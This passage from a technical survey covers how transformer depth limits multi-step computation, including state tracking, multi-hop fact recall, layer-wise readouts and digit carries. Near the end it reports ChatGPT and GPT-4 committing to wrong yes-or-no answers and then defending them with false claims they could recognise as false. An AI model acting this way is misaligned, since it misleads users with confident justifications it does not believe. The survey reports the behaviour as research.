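Combining facts in advance also takes a lot of storage. If people are linked by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "employer", a model that follows the links one at a time needs to store 20 facts per person. Storing the answer to every question that follows eight links, or hops, would take $20^8$, or 25.6 billion, facts per person. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for models with few layers. Without written steps, its constructions need either embeddings whose size grows as the number of relations raised to the number of hops, or a feed-forward step about as wide as the number of people times the number of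 relations. In experiments with one-layer models, accuracy without written steps fell sharply as the number of hops and relations increased.

Some computations can be done without most of their steps. To tell whether an initially off light is on after many flips of its switch, a model only has to count the flips, which one attention step can do, and check whether the number is odd. If the commands are "turn on" and "turn off" instead, only the last one matters. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of transformers' success to such cases, because a model that can reread its whole input can often look up an answer instead of keeping a running record.

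Liu and colleagues generalise this with the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks any system with a fixed number of states into simple components. If the system can be built from counters and resettable memories alone, a transformer can track it with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the number of steps, though the width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. Tracking five cups requires a component that is neither a counter nor a memory, so this shortcut doesn't work there unless TC0 = NC1.

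A walker in a corridor with a wall at each end is a particularly easy case. Its position depends only on where it last hit a wall and how it has moved since. A network can therefore find the latest hit and add up the moves after it. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for a corridor of any length, with a small addition to the standard design. In a network trained on this task, they found attention heads that picked out the wall hits.

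### What a few extra layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out what a transformer gains if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$. They prove that a decoder with

$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers can track any system with a fixed number of states over $n$ steps, including the five cups. Each doubling costs four layers instead of one, because the network also has to work out which positions to merge and clear away old results. For eight swaps the formula gives 17 layers, and one step per layer is at least as cheap for up to 25 swaps. For longer lists, doubling wins easily. By this formula, a 32-layer network can handle 64 swaps and an 80-layer network 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

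They also prove that $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+18$ layers are enough to decide whether two of $n$ points are connected. Two points are within $2^{\ell+1}$ links of each other if some midpoint is within $2^\ell$ links of both, so the network can double the distance it checks in each round. This reduces depth but greatly increases width, because the method needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. It also uses some attention heads without the causal mask, so a decoder-only transformer can't use it directly.

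A transformer whose depth grows with input length can therefore solve two tasks that a fixed-depth transformer probably can't solve at every length. Even logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for some other tasks, such as evaluating a circuit of any depth.

To test the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to track rearrangements of five objects over up to 1,024 steps. They recorded the longest sequence on which each network was still at least 95 percent accurate. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, the results fit

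$$L=4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

so each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theory. By this fit, 6 layers manage about 23 steps and 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped much less. Doubling the hidden size of a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven steps. These figures come from the best run at each size, so a typical run would do worse.

### Which scheme do trained networks use?

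These results suggest doubling, but they don't show how the networks arrive at their answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on about a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the objects' order after every rearrangement. Li, Guo and Andreas then compared the hidden states with what each scheme predicts.

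Their first test was probing, which checks whether a simple classifier can read the current order from the hidden state at each position, one layer at a time. In the eight-swap example, if the network computes one step per layer, the classifier should succeed at one position after layer 1, two after layer 2 and three after layer 3. If the number of steps covered doubles with each layer, it should succeed at two, four and eight. If the network uses a counting shortcut, all positions should become readable after a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.

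The other test, patching, shows which hidden states the model actually uses. The researchers changed the first rearrangement, which changes the final answer. They then replaced one layer's hidden states, from the start of the sequence up to some position, with those from the original run. The original answer returns only if the information about the first step is still within that stretch. In the eight-swap example, the stretch that has to be replaced grows by one position per layer if the model does one step per layer, and from position 1 to positions 2, 4 and 8 if it uses doubling, because the information moves right at that rate.

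Li and colleagues found doubling in all the models they analysed. Some models used only doubling. Others first computed whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. Counting the odd steps is enough to determine this, and the result rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models then used doubling to find the correct order among the remaining 60. Patching their early positions at middle layers only partly restored the answer, because the odd-or-even information had already moved to later positions.

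The researchers found no evidence that the models compute one step per layer, or that they track three objects purely by counting, although a pure counting method exists. The first result is unsurprising, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and couldn't have followed 100 steps one at a time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what models do with short sequences. The two tests are also better at ruling methods out than confirming them, because different algorithms can produce the same pattern.

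Chance partly determined which form a model learned, and changing only the order of the training data could switch it. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each form. Pythia models tended to learn plain doubling if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the odd-or-even version if they started from scratch. Plain doubling usually worked on longer sequences than the odd-or-even version did, but both failed abruptly not far beyond the training length.

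Liu and colleagues had found similar weaknesses. They trained networks with up to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using sequences of 100 steps, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on every system. But accuracy on the light-switch task fell when the share of flips differed from training, probably because the model had learned the right response only for numbers of flips it had often seen. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network, which updates its state step by step, kept perfect accuracy. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests one reason. On rearrangements of five objects, transformers learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length instead of one method that works for all.

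### Following facts learned in training

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tests chains of facts that a model has to remember from training, whereas the prompts in all the earlier tasks contain the information the model needs. In its larger dataset, 500 invented people form five tiers of 100. Each of 20 relations links every person in the lower four tiers to a random person in the next tier up. A 12-layer GPT-2 model learned all these facts from short profiles and also trained on some questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used new questions, and the model had to give the name immediately.

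The model could learn chains of up to four hops, but only with far more training questions for each extra hop.

| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with half as many questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9 | not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100 | 6.3 |

The number of possible combinations of relations seems to be the main reason. When all the four-hop questions had the same first two relations, 20,000 questions were enough. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed about as many questions as the small one.

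The four-hop model worked through the steps one after another across its layers. A classifier could read all the intermediate names from the hidden states at the last position, but not at other positions. Swapping in states from other questions showed that the first name mattered most at layer 1, the second at layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers.

Networks with fewer layers did worse on longer chains. The next table gives accuracy on a smaller dataset, with enough training questions for the 12-layer model to succeed.

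| Accuracy (%) | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

In each case, about one more layer than the number of hops was enough for at least 95 percent. This preliminary experiment doesn't establish the same relationship for longer chains.

Doubling is hard to use here because the question names the relations before the person, so the mask hides the person from all the relation tokens. To merge "teacher" and "instructor" in advance, the network would have to store the result of that combination for every person. For 500 people that takes roughly 4,500 bits, which would fit into one of this model's hidden states, but a large model has learned about far more people.

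The paper turns this into a lower bound. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person, then for some sets of relations $k$ hops require at least

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits per number, $d$ the hidden size and $H$ the number of heads. For the GPT-2 model at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't explain why four hops took about five layers. The experiments show what these models learned to do, and a more efficient arrangement may exist.

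Starting with easier questions greatly reduced the data needed. The model trained first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop questions. It then needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, instead of 2 million four-hop questions. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. With the gradual approach, the early layers learned the first lookup before the later layers had to build on it.

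### Moving written steps into the layers

Another way to teach a network intermediate steps is to train it with the steps written out and then remove them. Earlier work removed them one at a time. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) remove them in large groups that match the levels of a doubling scheme.

In their task, the network receives a row of $n$ values, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of $k$ of them. The input doesn't indicate which $k$ values count. With eight relevant values, the written steps would be four products of pairs, then two products of four values, and finally the answer. Training starts with all the steps visible. The next stage replaces the four pair products with blanks, and the third stage also blanks the two products of four. By the end, layer 1 computes the pair products, layer 2 the products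 of four and layer 3 the answer, all in a single pass.

In general, the method takes $\log_2 k$ layers and as many stages of training. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needs to grow only polynomially with $n$. Standard training methods can't learn the task from that many examples if the examples contain only inputs and final answers. In an experiment with 30 values, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer network reached 100 percent accuracy without writing any steps. Its attention patterns showed each layer combining the right pairs.

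The written steps help the network learn the task, which doesn't inherently need four layers. A single layer could count the relevant −1s and check whether the number is odd, if training could find the right positions. The proof also relies on a special mask and fixed switches to assign each level of the calculation to its own layer, and it keeps the blanks in the input as working space. The proof therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model could move its own reasoning, which is much less regular, into its layers in the same way.

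## At which layers do trained language models settle an answer?

In most of the open language models they have examined, researchers can read the answer from the hidden states well before the final layers, often between the middle and three quarters of the way up. The last layers mainly adjust probabilities, although they can still replace the answer. Some of these measurements also suggest that much of the models' depth goes unused.

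### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to a hidden state from a middle layer:

$$\tilde p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

Here $W$ holds the learned vectors for the vocabulary, and Norm is the rescaling that the network applies before its output. For "The capital of France is", the result at layer 20 is the prediction the model would make if the layers above added nothing. If "Paris" ranks first, layer 20 already encodes the answer in a form the output step can use. If it doesn't, layer 20 may still encode Paris in some other form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions below layer 21 for GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens therefore adds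 a small trained correction at each layer. The correction partly approximates what the layers above would compute, so an answer may appear at an earlier layer than with the logit lens.

Probing, as in the shuffle experiments, can detect only the facts that its classifier was trained to find. Patchscopes instead inserts a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe that state in words. This can recover names that the logit lens misses. But the layers that produce the description could also finish a lookup that was incomplete in the hidden state, so Patchscopes may suggest that the model settled a result at an earlier layer than it did.

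None of these readouts shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers skip a layer or patch in hidden states from another run, then see whether the output changes. Patching the state at a word that differs between the runs tests whether later computation still depends on that state, and patching the state at the last token tests whether the information has already arrived there. Interventions can mislead too, because they may put the network into conditions that didn't occur in training, and other layers may compensate for a skipped one.

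### First guesses and late changes

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75 percent of cases, because a common token is the best guess when there is little context to go on. About 80 percent of those predictions changed by the last layer.

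On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. Gupta and colleagues checked this by copying hidden states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the states at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them at a late layer. This means the model settled what kind of answer to give around the middle of the network, before it settled which answer to give. On the positive-or-negative task, "positive" stayed ahead on average up to the last layer.

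In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave models short family stories that ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The answer was always a single token. In all the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens began to show family words with high probability about two thirds of the way through the layers.

The last layers could still replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On stories with ten relationships, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right word first in up to 50 percent of cases at middle layers but in only 10 percent at the final layer, where it often predicted a blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was tuned for a chat format, which their prompts didn't use.

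### Following a two-hop question

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from him to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced both lookups through six models that are now old. It excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of", since those don't require two lookups.

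The table gives average layers for questions that the models answered correctly. The figures for the two names come from Patchscopes. The last column shows the first layer where a feed-forward step added the answer, as its top candidate, to the last token's state.

| Model (layers) | "John Lennon" readable at "Imagine" | Information reaches the last token | "Yoko Ono" readable at the last token | Feed-forward step promotes the answer |
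|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

In every model, the first lookup happens at the song title in the lower layers, then the result moves to the last token, where the second lookup happens. Each method's averages cover only the cases in which it found something. Patchscopes recovered the performer at the song title in 46 to 75 percent of correctly answered questions, so the models may have answered some of the others by a different process.

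Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could produce each fact separately. They suspected that the first lookup finished too late, in layers above the ones that store the second fact. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue from there. This back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

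That is good evidence that the model had the knowledge and could retrieve it by running the lower layers again. But a repair counted if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so the figures show what back-patching could repair at best. Back-patching also adds layers to the computation, so its success could mean either that the model had too few layers or that its upper layers lacked the knowledge. The timing evidence is mixed too. In four of the six models, the performer became readable later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in the other two it became readable slightly earlier.

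### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Well-known facts are poor test material because the combined answer may already be in a model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by fine-tuning models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The fine-tuning data also included two-hop questions about 450 invented couples. The test used 243 other couples, whose facts had appeared only separately in that data.

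Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could all recall the single facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but they scored no better than chance without written steps. The order in which the layers store the facts can't explain this by itself. If the facts were scattered at random over the layers, the first would lie below the second about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also tried to put the first facts below the second in Llama by training only the lower layers on the first and only the middle layers on the second. Accuracy stayed at chance, and training a middle layer to represent the spouse's name didn't help either.

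Llama did score above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, though it may then have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. It also scored above chance without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs. The strongest evidence for real two-hop recall comes from a test that combined an invented fact (a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala) with a real one (who created Scala). Llama answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It could recall the real fact on its own in about 65 percent of cases, so it often failed to combine facts that it could recall separately.

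Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on many single facts and on two-hop questions that used some of those facts. On new two-hop questions, accuracy eventually became perfect if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions, but stayed near chance if the model had seen the second fact only on its own.

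When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate name, and the upper layers must look up the second fact, which they never learned to do. In line with this, a simple linear map could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did with single facts, but not what they did with two-hop questions.

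Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using hidden states instead of words as input, and accuracy improved greatly. Second, they ran one block of four layers twice, so that both halves of the network shared weights, and this worked on every type of question. The second network was as deep as the original, so a lack of layers can't explain the original's failure.

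This explanation fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. The middle layers of their models learned the second fact from prompts that named the person, but in a two-hop question the person appears only as an intermediate result. Real facts about Scala occur in many contexts in ordinary training text, which may be why they are easier to use as a second step. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 models learn chains of invented facts when they see enough multi-hop questions during training.

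### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

The order that Biran and colleagues found starts to break down in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In two-hop questions, the intermediate name became readable before the final answer, as expected. In four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name became readable at the starting name at layer 5.6.

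A model that followed the chain one hop at a time could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once and that attention in the upper layers selects the answer. A longer question also contains more words that hint at the answer, which makes an early association easier to form.

An early trace of the answer doesn't necessarily decide the output. In the weaker GPT-J, disturbing the early states at the last few tokens affected the answer more than disturbing them at the starting name. The same disturbance at the last few tokens mattered much less in Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues also note that Patchscopes output from low layers is noisy, although the four-hop result for Llama remained after they filtered the outputs.

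Trained models don't have to resolve one hop per layer or double the number of hops resolved with each layer. A correct answer to a multi-hop question about real people and places may come partly from sequential lookups and partly from associations learned in training.

### Arithmetic at the last token

In "42 + 20 − 15 =", the causal mask allows the model to add 42 and 20 at the position of "20", before it reaches the equals sign. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) cut down Llama 3 8B step by step to see how little of the network could still do sums with three numbers, and found that the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers that early.

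First they kept tokens from exchanging any information about the particular sum in the lowest 15 of the 32 layers. To do this, they replaced the hidden state at each number with an average over many other sums that had the same number in the same place. The average still encodes the number and the type of task, but nothing about the other two numbers. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to other positions. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token could attend only to itself and the marker at the start of the text.

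This stripped-down network still solved 99.5 percent of the additions that the full model solved. Even without 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers, it reached 95.5 percent accuracy. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers. In both the full and the reduced network, the logit lens showed the right answer among the top three candidates from around layer 24.

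The experiment proves that early partial sums are unnecessary, but the full model may still compute them. The full model does rely on the same transfer, since blocking the last token's attention at the first transfer layer alone caused a large drop in performance on every task. Biran and colleagues' models, by contrast, completed the first lookup at an earlier position.

The pattern is also specific to plain arithmetic. On word problems about cookies, the reduced network kept at most 2 percent of the full model's correct answers, and it did no better on short Python programs. Pythia and GPT-J needed seven or eight transfer layers, and their reduced versions kept only 44 to 79 percent of the correct answers on sums with two numbers. All the numbers, including the answers, were single tokens, so digit order did not affect the results.

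Models can learn to compute more at earlier positions. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories, the models began to combine relationships while processing each story, before reaching the question.

### What the second half of the network does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, while it processed ten school maths problems. They measured how much each later layer changed its contribution:

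$$\frac{\left\lVert c^{(\ell)}-\bar c^{(\ell)}\right\rVert}{\left\lVert c^{(\ell)}\right\rVert}$$

Here $c^{(\ell)}$ is what layer $\ell$ normally adds to the hidden state, and $\bar c^{(\ell)}$ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing. A value of 0 means layer $\ell$ doesn't depend on the missing layer.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less and had almost no effect on later tokens, but the upper layers mattered about as much as the lower ones for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers do important work, but mostly in parallel, each refining the same prediction. Logit lens results support this, because the top five tokens started to match the final ones about halfway through the layers.

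They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers, either across the difficulty levels of a maths test or across questions with different numbers of hops, though they used only 20 examples per level. Separately, they tried to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

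*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The paper defines "effective depth" as the layer at which a model switches from building up its prediction to refining it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang measured it in three ways, shown here for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B.

| Sign of the switch | Everyday text | School maths | Competition maths |
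|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to reinforce existing features instead of erasing them | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Gap between the logit lens and the final prediction has halved | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| More than 30 percent of the top five tokens match the final ones | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Each row barely changes with difficulty, but the location of the switch differs between rows. About 30 percent of the layers only refine the prediction by the first measure, and fewer than 11 percent do by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the second measure put the switch at layer 1 for school maths and at layers 20 and 24 for the other two tasks. Their finding that larger models use a similar share of their layers is therefore more convincing than any particular estimate of that share.

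Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary Qwen models with versions trained to write long chains of thought. The reasoning versions didn't use more layers per token, so their better results probably come from the extra text.

### Do harder questions get more layers?

Both of these studies average over many tokens, which could hide the effect they were meant to detect. A hard maths problem takes more written steps than an easy one, but each token in those steps may be no harder to predict.

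Curth and colleagues' family stories avoid this, since each has one answer token and a known number of relationships. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer whatever the story's length, and it stayed poor. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In patching tests, which used at most 30 stories per setting, information usually started to move between positions at lower layers when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence limited for models without special training.

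Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on the task made the pattern clearer but reduced the model's general language ability. Csordás and colleagues had likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, though large pretrained models didn't. Pretrained models may therefore use a fixed amount of depth because of what they learned rather than because the architecture requires it.

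Evidence from 2026 also complicates the idea that layers mostly work independently. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured what neighbouring layers compute only in combination. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a hidden state $h$, the joint part for layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$U_{ij}(h)=g_j\left(h+g_i(h)\right)-g_j(h)$$

This is the change in layer $j$'s contribution that depends on layer $i$ having run first. For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. In Pythia-6.9B, training raised the joint part for pairs from 0.30 to 0.54 of the last layer's contribution, and for groups of six from 0.02 to 1.40. This fraction can exceed 1 because the parts can partly cancel. In all seven models and for every group size from two to six, removing the joint part hurt predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size.

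Layers therefore do build on each other, and they do so more as training proceeds. This needn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, because in the model that Kim and Lim map in detail, the strongest interactions are in the lower-middle layers. A strong interaction also isn't necessarily a reasoning step. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes from hidden states that most layers behave more like an ensemble whose errors average out, and don't assemble an answer stage by stage.

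### Is unused depth the real constraint?

Models probably don't fail two-hop questions for lack of layers. Models with 32 to 80 layers have more than enough for two lookups, and the eight-layer network of Zhang and colleagues failed or succeeded at the same depth depending on what its upper layers had learned. Training and design also affect how much depth a model uses. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that models depend more on their later layers when they start shallow and gain layers during training, or when they run the same layers repeatedly. *DepthBench* (2026) finds that the use of later layers also varies with the design of the connections that carry hidden states between layers.

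The depth limit still matters when a model leaves some of its depth unused. If the top half of an 80-layer model only refines a prediction, the model has about 40 layers for dependent lookups, so its practical limit is lower than the architecture's. The limit also constrains small networks, such as the two-layer models that mostly failed on two-hop questions about invented people.

It is less clear whether using more layers improves reasoning. The models that Curth and colleagues fully fine-tuned used the most layers but did worse on stories longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had no spare layers left. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned used fewer layers and did no worse on the longer stories, although those stories may have contained shortcuts.

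## Must the whole answer be settled before its first token?

No. Only the first token has to come out of the first pass, and every later token gets a pass of its own. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per pass:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model that writes a ten-line poem needs only an opening word at the start and has many more passes for the rest.

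How much later passes help depends on which part of the answer comes first. If the reply opens with "Yes", the model has to do whatever work leads to that answer before it writes anything, and later passes can only add the explanation.

### When the first digit depends on the last

The first digit of a sum can be the hardest to compute. For example, 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of the prompt changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1, because the digits in each of the other three columns add up to 9, so a carry from the units column passes through all of them. People who add on paper work from right to left and reach the first digit last, but a model that writes one digit per token has to start with it, so it must resolve the whole chain of carries in a single pass.

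To tell whether a carry reaches the top, the model can look for the first column from the left whose sum isn't 9. If that sum is 10 or more, a carry arrives; otherwise none does. Attention is well suited to this search once lower layers have added up the columns, so the model doesn't need one layer per column. It should therefore be able to add two numbers in one pass, as expected, since fixed-depth circuits can add. But it has to learn a less obvious method than the one taught in schools.

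Addition is much easier when the model writes the answer backwards. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) proves that an algorithm outputting the highest digit first needs access to all the digits of both numbers from the start, while one outputting the lowest digit first needs, at each step, only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. The answer doesn't show the carry, but the model can recover it. For example, if the previous column was 7 + 3 and the model wrote 0, there must be a carry.

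Lee and colleagues tested how digit order affects training by training a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits, with each digit as one token. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85 percent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the model failed with 1,000 examples but added almost perfectly with 4,000. In one comparison, accuracy was 87.2 percent for the usual order and 99.97 percent for the reversed one.

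Part of this gap may come from formatting. The reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end and the ordinary ones didn't, although Lee and colleagues had found that similar padding helped with both orders. They also found that when they fine-tuned models pretrained on ordinary text, the unfamiliar reversed format could lower accuracy.

It is also unclear whether reversal works by teaching the model the school method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers and found that they learned the higher digits of the answer before the lower ones, whether they wrote the answer forwards or reversed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) offers another reason the usual order is hard to learn. During training, the model sees the correct leading digits when it predicts the later ones, which may reveal enough for it to learn a shortcut instead of addition.

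### How far ahead do models look when they add?

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines how ordinary language models handle carries. It tests Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each number of addends. Mistral and Gemma write one digit per token, while Llama usually writes three.

One hypothesis is that a model looks only one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, it checks the tens column, where 4 + 9 = 13 guarantees a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, so the carry depends on the units, and the model has to guess. Adding more numbers allows larger carries, which make more column sums ambiguous. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so a column sum of 7, 8 or 9 might or might not reach 10, and the same problem occurs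 just below 20 and 30.

Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states gave the hypothesis some support. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the hundreds digit, the classifiers predicted the answer's tens digit much more accurately than its units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24 percent at every layer. Baeumel and colleagues then built five sets of 100 sums to separate the cases. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds digit.

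| Type of sum | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | yes | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | yes | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | yes | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | no | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | no | 71 | 86 | 100 |

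Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their errors where the hypothesis predicts them. Still, they evidently use the units to some extent, but not reliably. A model that used only the tens could not tell the last two types apart, so whatever it guessed, its scores on them should add up to about 100. Mistral's add up to 148 and Gemma's to 167.

The prediction by Baeumel and colleagues also fits the overall scores less closely than they suggest. They predict 97.4 percent accuracy for the first digit of a two-number sum, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0 percent, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95 percent accuracy overall, and Gemma does better than that.

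Adding more numbers brings other difficulties. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma got 96.5 percent of two-number sums completely right, but only 37.6 percent of four-number sums and 2.1 percent of six-number sums. Looking ahead too little can't explain errors in the last digit, which never depends on a carry, yet Gemma got that digit right in only 58 percent of four-number sums and Mistral in 64 percent.

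Llama's scores are the best evidence that the limit isn't inherent in a single pass. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to work out every digit and carry first, and it was almost perfect on all five types. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens, the first token was often wrong if the carry had to pass through more than one of the second token's columns. Llama resolved long carries where its tokenizer forced it to but often failed elsewhere, which suggests that the limit comes more from training than from architecture. All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

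### Saying yes or no first

The first token of a reply to a yes-or-no question is often the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" 98.4 percent of the time but was right in only 39.9 percent of cases. GPT-4 did so 95.7 percent of the time and was right in only 16.6 percent.

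Both models gave wrong answers and then justified them. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When Zhang and colleagues put such false claims to the same model in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The models had often made claims they could recognise as false, in support of a first word that was already in the text.

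The depth limit can't fully explain the wrong first word. Zhang and colleagues blame it because checking flight connections or primes takes many steps in a row, but they note that the theory applies only to sufficiently large inputs. A lack of layers would explain guessing, which would have given 50 percent, but GPT-4 scored far below that. Since every question of one kind had the same correct answer, the low score suggests a strong bias towards the wrong word, which a lack of layers would not explain.

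The architecture also lets a model contradict its first word. The next pass can read "No" and continue with a correction, as GPT-4 occasionally did. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models on examples in which an apology and the right answer follow a wrong one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. The remaining wrong answers still usually contained claims that the model would reject when asked about them separately.

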